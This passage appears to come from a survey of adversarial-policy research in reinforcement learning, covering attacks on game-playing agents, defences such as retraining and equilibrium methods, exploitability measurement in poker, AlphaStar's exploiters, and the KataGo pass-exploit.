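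Wu and colleagues trained each attack from eight random starting points and averaged the results. In You Shall Not Pass, their adversary won about 60% of games, compared with about 50% for plain PPO, and it reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In simulated Pong it won 100%, compared with 90% for plain PPO. With a constant $\lambda$, the adversary did no better than plain PPO in You Shall Not Pass, and with weights based on random importance scores it won only about 40%. The deviation term was therefore useless or harmful unless it was concentrated on the moments when the adversary's body influenced the victim's decision.

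The 50% for plain PPO is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same attack on the same game. The 86% is from the best of five runs, while the 50% is an average over eight. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of starting states. Win rates from different papers are not comparable, so an attack's improvement can be judged only against a baseline that the same researchers reran.

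The attack also needs more access than its predecessor, since it uses the victim's observations and actions. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who shares the environment can see both, but concede that the attack would be harder if the attacker had to infer them. Their claim that both are visible is easy to accept for a Pong paddle, which moves up or down, but harder to accept for a humanoid that sends commands to 17 joints at once.

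### When hurting the victim and winning come apart

In a zero-sum game, an adversary that maximizes its own reward automatically minimizes the victim's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, point out that the rewards in most real games are only roughly zero-sum. A draw may penalize both players, and designers often add rewards for moving naturally or gathering resources. An adversary can then improve its score without doing the victim any harm. Their attack maximizes the difference between the two players' expected returns:

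$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \big( V^{\alpha} - V^{\nu} \big).$$

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective has the same solution as the old one if the game is strictly zero-sum, because then $V^\nu = -V^\alpha$ and the difference is $2V^\alpha$. They also prove that an idealised form of their update never reduces the difference, although the algorithm they run replaces part of that update with PPO's clipping. The attacker must know the victim's reward at every step, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because games usually display scores, losses and resources to both sides.

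The gain was largest in StarCraft II, a strategy video game with many intermediate rewards, where the new adversary won 98% of games and one trained with plain PPO won 31%. The gain was smaller in the robot games, where the two rewards were already closer to opposites. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner won 26% of games against the new adversary and 48% against the PPO one.

In Sumo Ants the new adversary still rarely won, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of games by jumping to the ground before the victim had touched it. This counts as a draw under the original rules, which Guo and colleagues kept. The behaviour follows from the training objective. If a win earns 1 and a draw or a loss earns −1, as in the original training, an adversary that considers only its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. But the difference between its reward and the victim's is 2 for a win, 0 for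 a draw and −2 for a loss, so an adversary trained to maximise that difference should force a draw when it can't win.

Masking the victim's view of the adversary made almost no difference to the ants' results, so this adversary exposed a flaw in the rules, not in the victim's network. In the same test on StarCraft II, a masked victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the PPO adversary, but in only 24% against the new one. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger attack, but it also means that most of the new adversary's wins didn't depend on what the victim saw of it. The new adversary may simply have been the better player. Finding an opponent that loses to the victim but beats the adversary, as Wang and colleagues tried to do in Go, would help to settle this.

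### Copying the victim or reading its network

An adversary can also improve by using predictions of the victim's actions. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train an imitator alongside the adversary. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the victim's, while the imitator learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the victim's. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary takes this prediction as an extra input, so its policy has the form $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s, \tilde{a}_\nu)$. In a second version, the imitator is also trained to reduce the adversary's reward, which makes it a somewhat tougher opponent than the victim it copies.

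Bui and colleagues kept the difference in rewards as the adversary's objective, and reran both earlier methods over 1,000 games each. Their stronger version, which added an imitator, won 67% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 56% for plain PPO and 68% for the difference objective without an imitator, so imitation added nothing there. Imitation did raise the win rate from 80% to 89% in Kick and Defend, and from 36% to 72% in Sumo Humans. In Sumo Humans, the adversary learned to balance on both knees and dodge the victim's charges, which looks more like competent defence than the strange postures of the 2019 adversaries.

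| Attack | Change to the search | You Shall Not Pass, plain PPO → new attack | Another game, plain PPO → new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reward for changing the victim's actions | 50% → 60% | Pong: 90% → 100% |
| Guo and colleagues | Lower the victim's return as well | 52% → 74% | StarCraft II: 31% → 98% |
| Bui and colleagues | Predict the victim's next action | 56% → 67% | Sumo Humans: 22% → 72% |

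Bui and colleagues then blinded the adversaries by setting their observations of the victim to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but the PPO adversary's fell only from 56% to 48%. The adversary had evidently learned a routine that works on this runner more or less regardless of what the runner does. In Sumo Humans, the blinded PPO adversary won no games, while the first version of the imitation attack still won 69%. That comparison favours the imitation attack, because its imitator still received observations of the victim and passed its predictions to the adversary.

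An attacker with white-box access doesn't need an imitator. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), the adversary observes the target's internal state at every timestep. These adversaries learned faster at first than ones without this access, and they ended up stronger. The method suits red teaming better than outside attacks, because a system's owner can always read its activations and few outsiders can. In the same study, agents trained with white-box adversaries in single-player environments coped better when conditions changed.

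### Teams and bystanders

All these attacks use a single adversary that sees the whole game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses adversaries with a partial view to attack teams. In one of its two simulated games, a team of predators (the victims) chases faster prey (the adversaries) around obstacles. At any moment some predators may be hidden or out of range, and the best way to flee depends on how many are in view. SUB-PLAY therefore trains a separate policy for each possible number of visible predators and switches between them as that number changes.

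Splitting the problem in this way weakens the attack unless the attacker corrects for it, because some cases are rare and their policies get little practice. In games with two prey and three predators, where each predator had a one-in-four chance of being hidden, prey trained by ordinary victim-play were caught in 78% of episodes. With separate policies alone, this rose to 83%. It fell to 58% when the attacker also shared experience between similar cases and kept the best version of each policy. Across all tests, the attack reduced the predators' performance by 27% to 50% more than victim-play did, depending on what limited the prey's view. Training the attacker took about 2% as long as training the victims.

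The adversarial prey did almost as well when they could not see the predators. Ma and colleagues report that the prey tended to run to the edge of the map at full speed. Their advantage was specific to the trained predators, as one would expect if they had found a real weakness rather than a strategy that works against any slow pursuer. When the pursuers followed a simple hand-written rule, the adversarial prey were caught slightly more often than prey that just moved in straight lines and changed direction after collisions.

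In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the adversaries don't even oppose the victims. They are bystanders, such as StarCraft II soldiers that belong to neither army, or other cars in a driving simulator. The attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards, so the adversaries' own reward is a weighted sum of ways in which the victims might fail, for instance by taking damage or running out of time. Since bystanders see only part of the scene, the attacker also trains a network $m$ to estimate how much each step contributed to the final result $R$, by minimizing

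$$\Big( R - \sum_t m(o_t) \Big)^2,$$

where $o_t$ is what the adversaries observe at step $t$. This converts a single reward at the end into feedback at every step, which is another way around the exploration problem. On a map with eight soldiers on each side, two adversaries trained with this method needed 2 million episodes, while a conventional reward took 18 million.

The victims' win rate on that map fell from 95% to 8%. In a highway simulation with three victims and three adversarial cars, it fell from 100% to 12%. These figures compare games with and without an attack. A control with bystanders that move at random, like the random opponents that Gleave and colleagues used, would show how much of the drop comes from extra bodies being in the way. The win rate also doesn't measure whether any driver could have avoided the adversary, which matters on a road.

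### Retraining against a stronger adversary

Defenders can benefit from retraining against stronger attacks. Guo and colleagues retrained one copy of their StarCraft II victim against the PPO adversary and another against their own, stronger adversary. The first copy avoided defeat in 87% of games against the PPO adversary but only 4% against the stronger one. The second avoided defeat in 99% and 89%, respectively. Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern in Kick and Defend, where a kicker retrained against the PPO adversary won 31% of games against their best attack and one retrained against that attack won 91%. These results suggest that a developer who can retrain only once should use the strongest adversary available.

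These tests all use adversaries trained before the victim was retrained. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains a new adversary against the defended victim, is much harder to withstand. When Gleave and colleagues tried this in 2019, the new adversary won as often as the first had. Five rounds of retraining likewise failed to protect the predators in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

Retraining can also damage ordinary play. Wu and colleagues' retrained victim could beat the adversary but could no longer beat ordinary opponents. Guo and colleagues avoided this by mixing adversarial and normal games in retraining. Their runner's win rate against a regular opponent was 60% before retraining and 59% after. Retraining against neutral adversaries raised one StarCraft II team's win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

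Ma and colleagues also tested two defences that change how the victims are deployed. One was to keep fine-tuning the victims' policy so that the attacker's target moves, which had little effect. A theorem by Bui and colleagues suggests why small changes may not help much. If the victim's new policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the old one in every state (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies), the best score an adversary can reach changes by at most

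$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;\max_s|\Delta r(s)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two players' rewards. A victim that changes only slightly therefore stays almost as exploitable as before. In practice the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible change in score unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003, so it can't by itself account for the failure of fine-tuning.

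The other defence was to draw the victims' policy from a pool. If the attacker had trained against the entire pool, the attack lost less than 0.3% of its effect. Keeping part of the pool secret did not reliably protect the victims either. If the attacker had trained against only a third of the policies, the results ranged from a 43% loss of effect to a gain of almost 10%.

### Defences with guarantees

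Alternately retraining the victim and the adversary may never converge, for the same reason that self-play can cycle. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) show analytically in *PATROL* that it can fail to converge even in simple zero-sum games. In their experiments, the resulting policies also remained vulnerable to attack.

One way to break the cycle is to have the adversary learn much faster than the victim. The adversary then stays close to a best response, so the victim learns to do well against the worst case instead of the last opponent it met. Ma and colleagues describe a two-timescale defence of this kind by Liu and others, who considered attackers with only partial control over the opponent. Such an attacker can produce fewer behaviours than one with full control, so the victim has less to prepare for. The protection depends on the defender's estimate of how much control a real attacker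 would have.

PATROL looks for the equilibrium directly. Let $v(\pi, \sigma)$ again be the victim's average score with policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\sigma$. At an equilibrium $(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$ of a zero-sum game,

$$v(\pi, \sigma^*) \;\le\; v(\pi^*, \sigma^*) \;\le\; v(\pi^*, \sigma) \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \sigma.$$

The right-hand inequality guarantees a score of at least the value of the game, but that score may still be poor. If the rules favour the blocker, even a perfect runner will lose often, though never because of a weakness that a better policy would lack.

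Guo and colleagues prove that their training method converges to an equilibrium, even when the score depends on the policies in complicated ways. In tests ranging from small matrix games to the MuJoCo robots and StarCraft II, their agents resisted existing attacks better than agents trained by self-play or fictitious play, and also did better against ordinary opponents. But the proof concerns the limit of training, and real training stops after a finite number of steps, at an unknown distance from that limit. The proof also assumes two players and a strictly zero-sum game. The 2021 attack by several of the same researchers was most successful in games that are not strictly zero-sum.

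*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested PATROL independently. On a StarCraft II map with one soldier on each side, victims trained with PATROL won 98% of games without an attack and 82% under attack, compared with 4% under attack for undefended victims. When the researchers changed the density of adversaries on the map and retrained them, the defended victims' win rate fell to 38%. The theorem covers a single opponent in a zero-sum game, so this result doesn't contradict it, but a real attacker need not keep to those conditions.

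Extending the guarantee to teams would be difficult. Ma and colleagues note that even approximating an equilibrium in multi-agent competition is at least as hard as PPAD-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. They conclude that the policies of deployed teams will remain exploitable, and recommend varying and regularly replacing the policies in the pool so that an attacker has less time to study any one of them.

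## Measuring how beatable poker and board-game programs are

Some card and board games are small enough for a computer to work out the best response to a program exactly. In those games, researchers can check a learned adversary against the exact answer, then use the same method in larger games. Nobody knows the best response to a simulated wrestler or penalty taker, so researchers can't tell how much of that player's exploitability an adversary has found.

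### Exact best responses

A computer finds an exact best response by working backwards from the end of the game. In poker this is complicated by hidden cards, because the adversary must act the same way in all situations that it can't tell apart. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe the standard method. The computer first follows every branch of the game to its end. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the deal and the victim's choices allow the ending $h$, and let $u(h)$ be the adversary's winnings there. A set $I$ of endings that look identical to the adversary has the value

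$$V(I) = \sum_{h \in I} p(h)\,u(h).$$

The computer then works back towards the start. Where the victim or the dealer acts, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the adversary acts, it keeps only the branch with the largest value. The total at the start is what a perfect adversary wins on average, and the branches it kept are the best response.

It is easy to measure how beatable a program is in Leduc poker, a toy game that researchers use as a test case. According to *StratFormer* (2026), the game has only 936 situations that a player can tell apart. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states, and a computer that examined three billion a second would need ten years. Johanson and colleagues reduced the work to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. Much of the reduction came from reusing calculations.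 The victim can't see the adversary's cards, so its probability of choosing each action is the same whichever of up to 1,326 hands the adversary holds, and the computer needs to look up those probabilities only once for all the hands.

The researchers then measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The programs' exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 422 mbb. The least exploitable program still lost by 3 mbb to the top-ranked one, whose exploitability was 300. Another program, with an exploitability of 399, won the event that rewarded total winnings against all entrants.

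Match results are therefore a poor guide to worst-case performance. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact exploitability because a program can do well against fixed opponents by exploiting their quirks while remaining vulnerable itself. But the worst case may also be unlikely. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent could win the full 135 mbb from the best program without already knowing its complete strategy.

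Poker programs of the time solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together, then applied the solution to real poker. As the solving algorithm ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but exact measurement showed that in real poker it fell at first and then slowly rose, a problem developers could not otherwise have seen.

Rudolph and colleagues needed only about 30 to 90 seconds per policy for their five games, which have 6 million to 27 million distinguishable situations each. They argue that Leduc poker is a poor stand-in for large games because a program can do well in Leduc by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, while in a large game it must play well in situations it has never encountered.

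### A shortcut for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, is too large for computing an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed an approximation called local best response. The adversary keeps a probability for each hand the victim might hold. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies every probability by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales them to add up to 1. Knowing these chances requires gray-box access to the victim.

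To choose its own action, the adversary looks one step ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. It values a bet of $a$ chips at

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the cost of staying in, $f$ is the probability that the victim folds, and $w$ is the adversary's chance of winning if the victim stays. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, staying in costs nothing, and the adversary is considering a bet of 100. The victim would fold 40% of the time, and the adversary would beat 35% of the hands that stay in. The bet is worth $0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (0.35 \times 200 - 0.65 \times 100) = 43$ chips. If the adversary's hand beats 40% of all the hands the victim might hold, checking is worth 40, so it bets.

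Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including those that finished second and third in 2016. Fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three in that year's matches. The local adversary won more than 3,180 mbb from each program, over four times what the program would have lost by folding every hand. Even an adversary that could only fold or call won between 407 and 1,048 mbb.

The method also helped to identify why the programs were beatable. Two of them lost over 4,700 mbb to an adversary that used only the bet sizes in their own simplified games. Their strategies already included responses to those bets, so the loss must have come mainly from grouping different hands together.

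The shortcut failed badly against a fifth program, which didn't group hands but planned for only four actions (fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything). When Lisý and Bowling limited the local adversary to the same four actions, it lost 536 mbb, whereas a full best response with those actions wins 90. With 56 bet sizes available, the local adversary won 2,403, so the first test alone would have made a highly exploitable program look safe.

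The local adversary's main weakness is that it bets too early. Against an opponent that always calls, the best response is to wait for the last card and then bet everything if its hand is more likely to win than lose, which wins about 50 big blinds a hand. The local adversary won 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling stopped it from betting in the first two rounds, it won 49. The same restriction raised its winnings against Slumbot, the runner-up in 2016, from 763 to 3,763 mbb, so the original search had missed most of Slumbot's weakness.

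### Learning the best response

Local best response depends on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced these with a neural network and a deeper search, so that the method could work in other games. Their adversary chooses each move as follows:

1. It guesses the victim's hidden information, such as its cards, using probabilities calculated from the victim's policy. Go and chess have no hidden information, so the adversary skips this step.
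2. It simulates the rest of the game. On its own turns, it prefers moves that its network rates highly, that have worked well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. On the victim's turns, it uses the victim's own policy.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the final result. If the game is already over, the adversary uses the actual result. It then updates its estimates for the moves that led there.
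4. After many simulations, it chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

Programs trained by self-play usually simulate the opponent's moves with their own policy. An adversary that uses the victim's policy instead can find moves that would fail against a good player but work against the victim.

The network learns from the adversary's games. It outputs a predicted result $v$ and a probability $p(a)$ for each move, and training minimizes

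$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $q(a)$ is the share of simulations that chose move $a$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The first term improves the predictions and the second teaches the network to propose the moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the weights small. A better network then makes the next search better.

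An attacker who can observe only the victim's actions could train a copy of the victim's policy and use the copy in the simulations. Timbers and colleagues point out that a poor copy weakens the adversary but doesn't invalidate the lower bound.

### How tight the learned bound is

Timbers and colleagues first tested their method on victims whose exploitability they could calculate. Some victims followed trivial rules, and others used the sensible but imperfect strategy that an equilibrium-finding algorithm had reached when it was stopped after ten rounds.

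| Game | Victim | Adversary's result as a share of the exact best response |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random moves | 98% |
| Limit hold'em | Random moves | 90% |
| Limit hold'em | Always raises | 89% |
| Goofspiel (a bidding game) with 4 to 6 cards | Stopped after ten rounds | 96% to almost 100% |
| Scotland Yard (a pursuit game) on four small maps | Stopped after ten rounds | 95% to almost 100% |

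These bounds are tight. In limit hold'em, the local best response found only 65% of the random player's exploitability, compared with 90% for the learned adversary. But the victims are either very simple or play very small games, because those are the cases where the exact exploitability is available. The percentages also become unreliable as a victim approaches perfect play, because a tiny absolute error is then a large share of its remaining exploitability.

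Results against a serious program in a large game are less encouraging. The learned adversary won 1,259 mbb from a reconstruction of Slumbot, more than the local best response had won when it was free to bet in every round. But the local best response had won as much as 4,020 mbb from the original Slumbot when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until later rounds to bet. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned bound was less than a third of the true exploitability. The general method needed no poker expertise, but delaying the bets, a simple use of such expertise, improved the result more than the extra learning and search did.

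### Go with and without a curriculum

Timbers and colleagues also trained adversaries against two Go programs they had built from the published design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. The two programs learned to predict results in slightly different ways. Each victim ran 800 simulations before a move, but the adversary's search modelled the victim using only its network, which takes much less computation.

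The adversary won about 20% of its games against one program and 40% against the other. The first program was weaker in direct play, winning only 23% of its games against the second. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the first was less exploitable, but these win rates can't establish that. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an adversary that plays both colours equally often and wins a share $w$ of its games averages $2w - 1$. At 40% this is −0.20, which is below the 0 that a copy of the victim would average. The results show which program better resisted this search, but they don't give a useful lower bound on the exploitability of either.

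The researchers then trained the adversary on a curriculum, starting against a victim with one simulation per move and moving up to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the published graph, give 90% against the program without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. Even the lower figure corresponds to an average score of 0.30, so the program was clearly exploitable and the earlier adversaries had failed because they were hard to train.

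Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. They used a similar search in their own attack on KataGo, an open-source Go program.

### Exploiters inside the training of AlphaStar

Developers can look for exploits during training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues did this for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program, by training adversaries alongside the agents they meant to deploy (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Their "league" had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters played only against the current main agents, and the other six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

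*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) explains that a finished main exploiter joins the pool of opponents for the next version of the main agent, which then learns to correct the weakness the exploiter found. The main agent plays more games against the opponents that beat it most often. The researchers occasionally reset the exploiters to a network trained on human games so that the exploiters would look for new strategies. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days.

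Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters by removing them in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The main agents' Elo rating was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. A measure of how well the whole league withstood rival leagues was 6%, 35% and 62% in the same three setups.

The main exploiters became less successful over the full training run, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters no longer had enough training time. When the developers of *TStarBot-X* (2020) built a similar league with less computing power, they had to shorten the exploiters' training. With less training, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the constantly improving main agent, even though it still had weaknesses.

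AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on StarCraft II's official server. They played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play.

### Stratego and the limits of measurement

Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play it better than the best humans. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, had some opportunity to search for exploits because he played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks and knew that it would not adapt to him. He received extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

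These 20 games are better evidence than a series of games against strangers, but they are very few for finding a program's weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries needed 20 million timesteps of practice against much weaker victims. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games at the 2025 world championship, where it faced more styles of play but each opponent had less chance to learn its weaknesses.

Timbers and colleagues' method can't be applied directly to Stratego because it needs an exact probability for every possible hidden state. Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ arrangements of the pieces, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em. Ataraxos uses a network trained to predict the hidden pieces, and an adversary might do the same, though its predictions would add another source of error.

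*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) measured the exploitability of Ataraxos's search method and several alternatives, but only in Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a two-by-two board. One of the alternatives seemed to make the strongest starting strategies for Leduc and Goofspiel slightly more exploitable, even with extra computing time. Small games like these can show that more search before each move doesn't guarantee safer play when information is hidden, but not how exploitable Ataraxos is in Stratego.

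### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is stronger evidence that a program has no serious weakness when the search method usually finds such weaknesses where they exist. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 90% chance that a program has a serious weakness, and that the search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls only to $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)$, or 82%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to 31%.

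Evaluators rarely know this success rate, but they can test the search on victims with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did with their simple poker players. They say this was particularly helpful while developing the method. The most useful test victims would resemble the real target in strength and complexity, since finding the flaw in a player that always calls is weak evidence that the search could find one in Slumbot.

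A published estimate should also give enough detail for readers to judge the search for weaknesses, starting with the attacker's access to the victim. The reported computing budget should include failed attempts and tuning settings as well as the final run. Timbers and colleagues report using about 128 AI chips to generate games in each experiment and four to train the network. The results in poker and Go show that readers need to know which actions the adversary could take, whether it was trained with a curriculum and how much search the victim used.

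The number of training runs from different random starting points, or seeds, also matters. In one of Rudolph and colleagues' games, a training method reached perfect play from some seeds but not others, with identical settings. An attacker who tries several seeds can fairly report the best adversary, but should replay it on fresh games before reporting its score, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing training methods. They picked each method's five best settings in a first round, then ran them again with ten new seeds and reported those results separately.

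## Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots may have lost to their adversaries because they were poor players, but KataGo is a strong one. David Wu released this free Go program in 2019, and many professionals use it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues chose it as their victim because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their first adversary won through a quirk of computer scoring and failed once KataGo looked a few moves ahead. Their second used a method that people can learn, and it beat KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far above human level.

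### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or "eyes", is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it is still on the board.

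A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for every stone it has on the board and every empty intersection it surrounds. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them, or play on if they disagree. A computer needs a fixed rule instead, and the first attack exploited that rule.

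### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, or heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability of being the best, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Other heads predict such things as which player will end up owning each point, which speeds up training, but they are not used to choose moves.

KataGo then improves on the network's first impression with a tree search. Each visit starts from the current position, follows a line of play and adds one new position to the tree. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

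$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored so far after that move, and $\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it. The search has tried the move $n(c)$ times out of $N$ tries at that point in the tree, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of exploration. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the signs and follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. After the last visit, KataGo usually plays the move it tried most often.

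Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $N$ is 100. A move with an average value of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 79 tries scores 0.66. Another move, with an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.1 and only four tries, scores 0.70, so the search tries it next. But a move with a probability of 0.001 earns a bonus of only 0.01 even if the search has never tried it, so the search will probably neglect it. Search can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but the network also steers the search and evaluates the positions it reaches.

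The two heads learn from self-play games, much as Timbers and colleagues' adversary learned from its own games. The policy head learns to match the results of the search, and the value head learns to predict who will win.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate its Elo rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. They calculated these ratings by chaining together matches between several programs, a method that relies on ratings being transitive. That assumption is reasonable for programs that play ordinary Go, but the attack shows that it does not hold for every opponent.

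### How the adversary trained

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by victim-play against a frozen KataGo. They kept most of KataGo's own training procedure but changed the search. Like Timbers and colleagues, they used the adversary's network to choose the adversary's moves and the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.

The researchers built two main versions of this search. The sampled version draws each of KataGo's replies directly from its policy head. This takes little computation, but it models a KataGo that never searches, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. The recursive version runs KataGo's own search every time the adversary simulates a reply. With matching settings it models KataGo exactly, but it takes far more computation. An adversary with 600 visits that simulates an opponent with 4,096 needs about 2.5 million extra visits for a single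 move. The researchers trained with the sampled version and kept the recursive one for tests.

The adversary's network started from random weights, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. It had six blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth as much computation.

A random network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, which leaves it little to learn from. The extra heads helped because even a lost game shows which player ended up owning each point. The researchers also used a curriculum. Wu's project had saved versions of KataGo throughout its training, and the adversary played early ones first, then moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Timbers and colleagues had also raised their victim's search budget in stages, but did not vary the age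 of its network.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary's curriculum had six stages, all against KataGo networks playing without search. The first opponent was a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the strongest available. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip). Training KataGo had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used at most 0.13% as much computation. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network without search.

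The adversary won by claiming one corner, letting KataGo surround the rest of the board, and leaving some weak stones inside KataGo's area. It then passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

A human would award KataGo nearly the whole board, because it could easily capture the adversary's weak stones. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) explain in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the scoring program reaches a different result because it removes only stones that are certain to die, and the weak stones could survive if KataGo never attacked them. The program then gives an empty region to a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. KataGo's large area also borders the adversary's weak stones, so its empty points count for neither player. The adversary's corner contains none of KataGo's stones, so it counts in full.

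Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and played on and won in the other three. In every game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. The predicted margin was a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, close to the actual 98.8%, so a network of this kind can judge such positions if it has trained on them.

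### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had won these games under any rules people use. *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains much of this argument. Some commenters thought that KataGo had learned to pass as a courtesy to human opponents, or that the researchers had tested it under rules it had never trained on.

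Neither explanation holds up. KataGo trains under many sets of rules and receives the current rules as an input. Wang and colleagues used the rules most common in its training and turned off the optional features that make it pass early for people's convenience. One critic objected that the training rules sometimes let KataGo leave dead stones on the board without losing points, but withdrew the objection after finding that this exception did not apply to the positions in question.

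A stronger objection is that the policy head exists to suggest moves to the search, and hardly anyone uses KataGo without search. In the same discussion, a commenter relays Wu's report that KataGo stopped making the losing pass with even a tiny amount of search. This conflicted with the first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with enough search to be near-superhuman.

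The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had only eight visits per move. The recursive search raised the win rate to 88% at eight visits, but it dropped to 8% at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32. The pass attack exploited a real error in the network, but the error would not trouble an ordinary user of the program.

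The researchers then removed the error and attacked again. They changed KataGo's code so that the program could not pass while it had a legal move outside territory that was certain to be its own. The patched version was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits. The pass adversary lost every game against the patched version.

The patch created a small weakness. In a position known as seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The patched KataGo usually could not pass in these positions. A separate adversary, trained from an early KataGo network, learned to set them up. It beat the patched program but lost to the original. A win against a patched victim may therefore exploit only the patch, so researchers need to test every new adversary against the unpatched program too.

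### Capturing a ring

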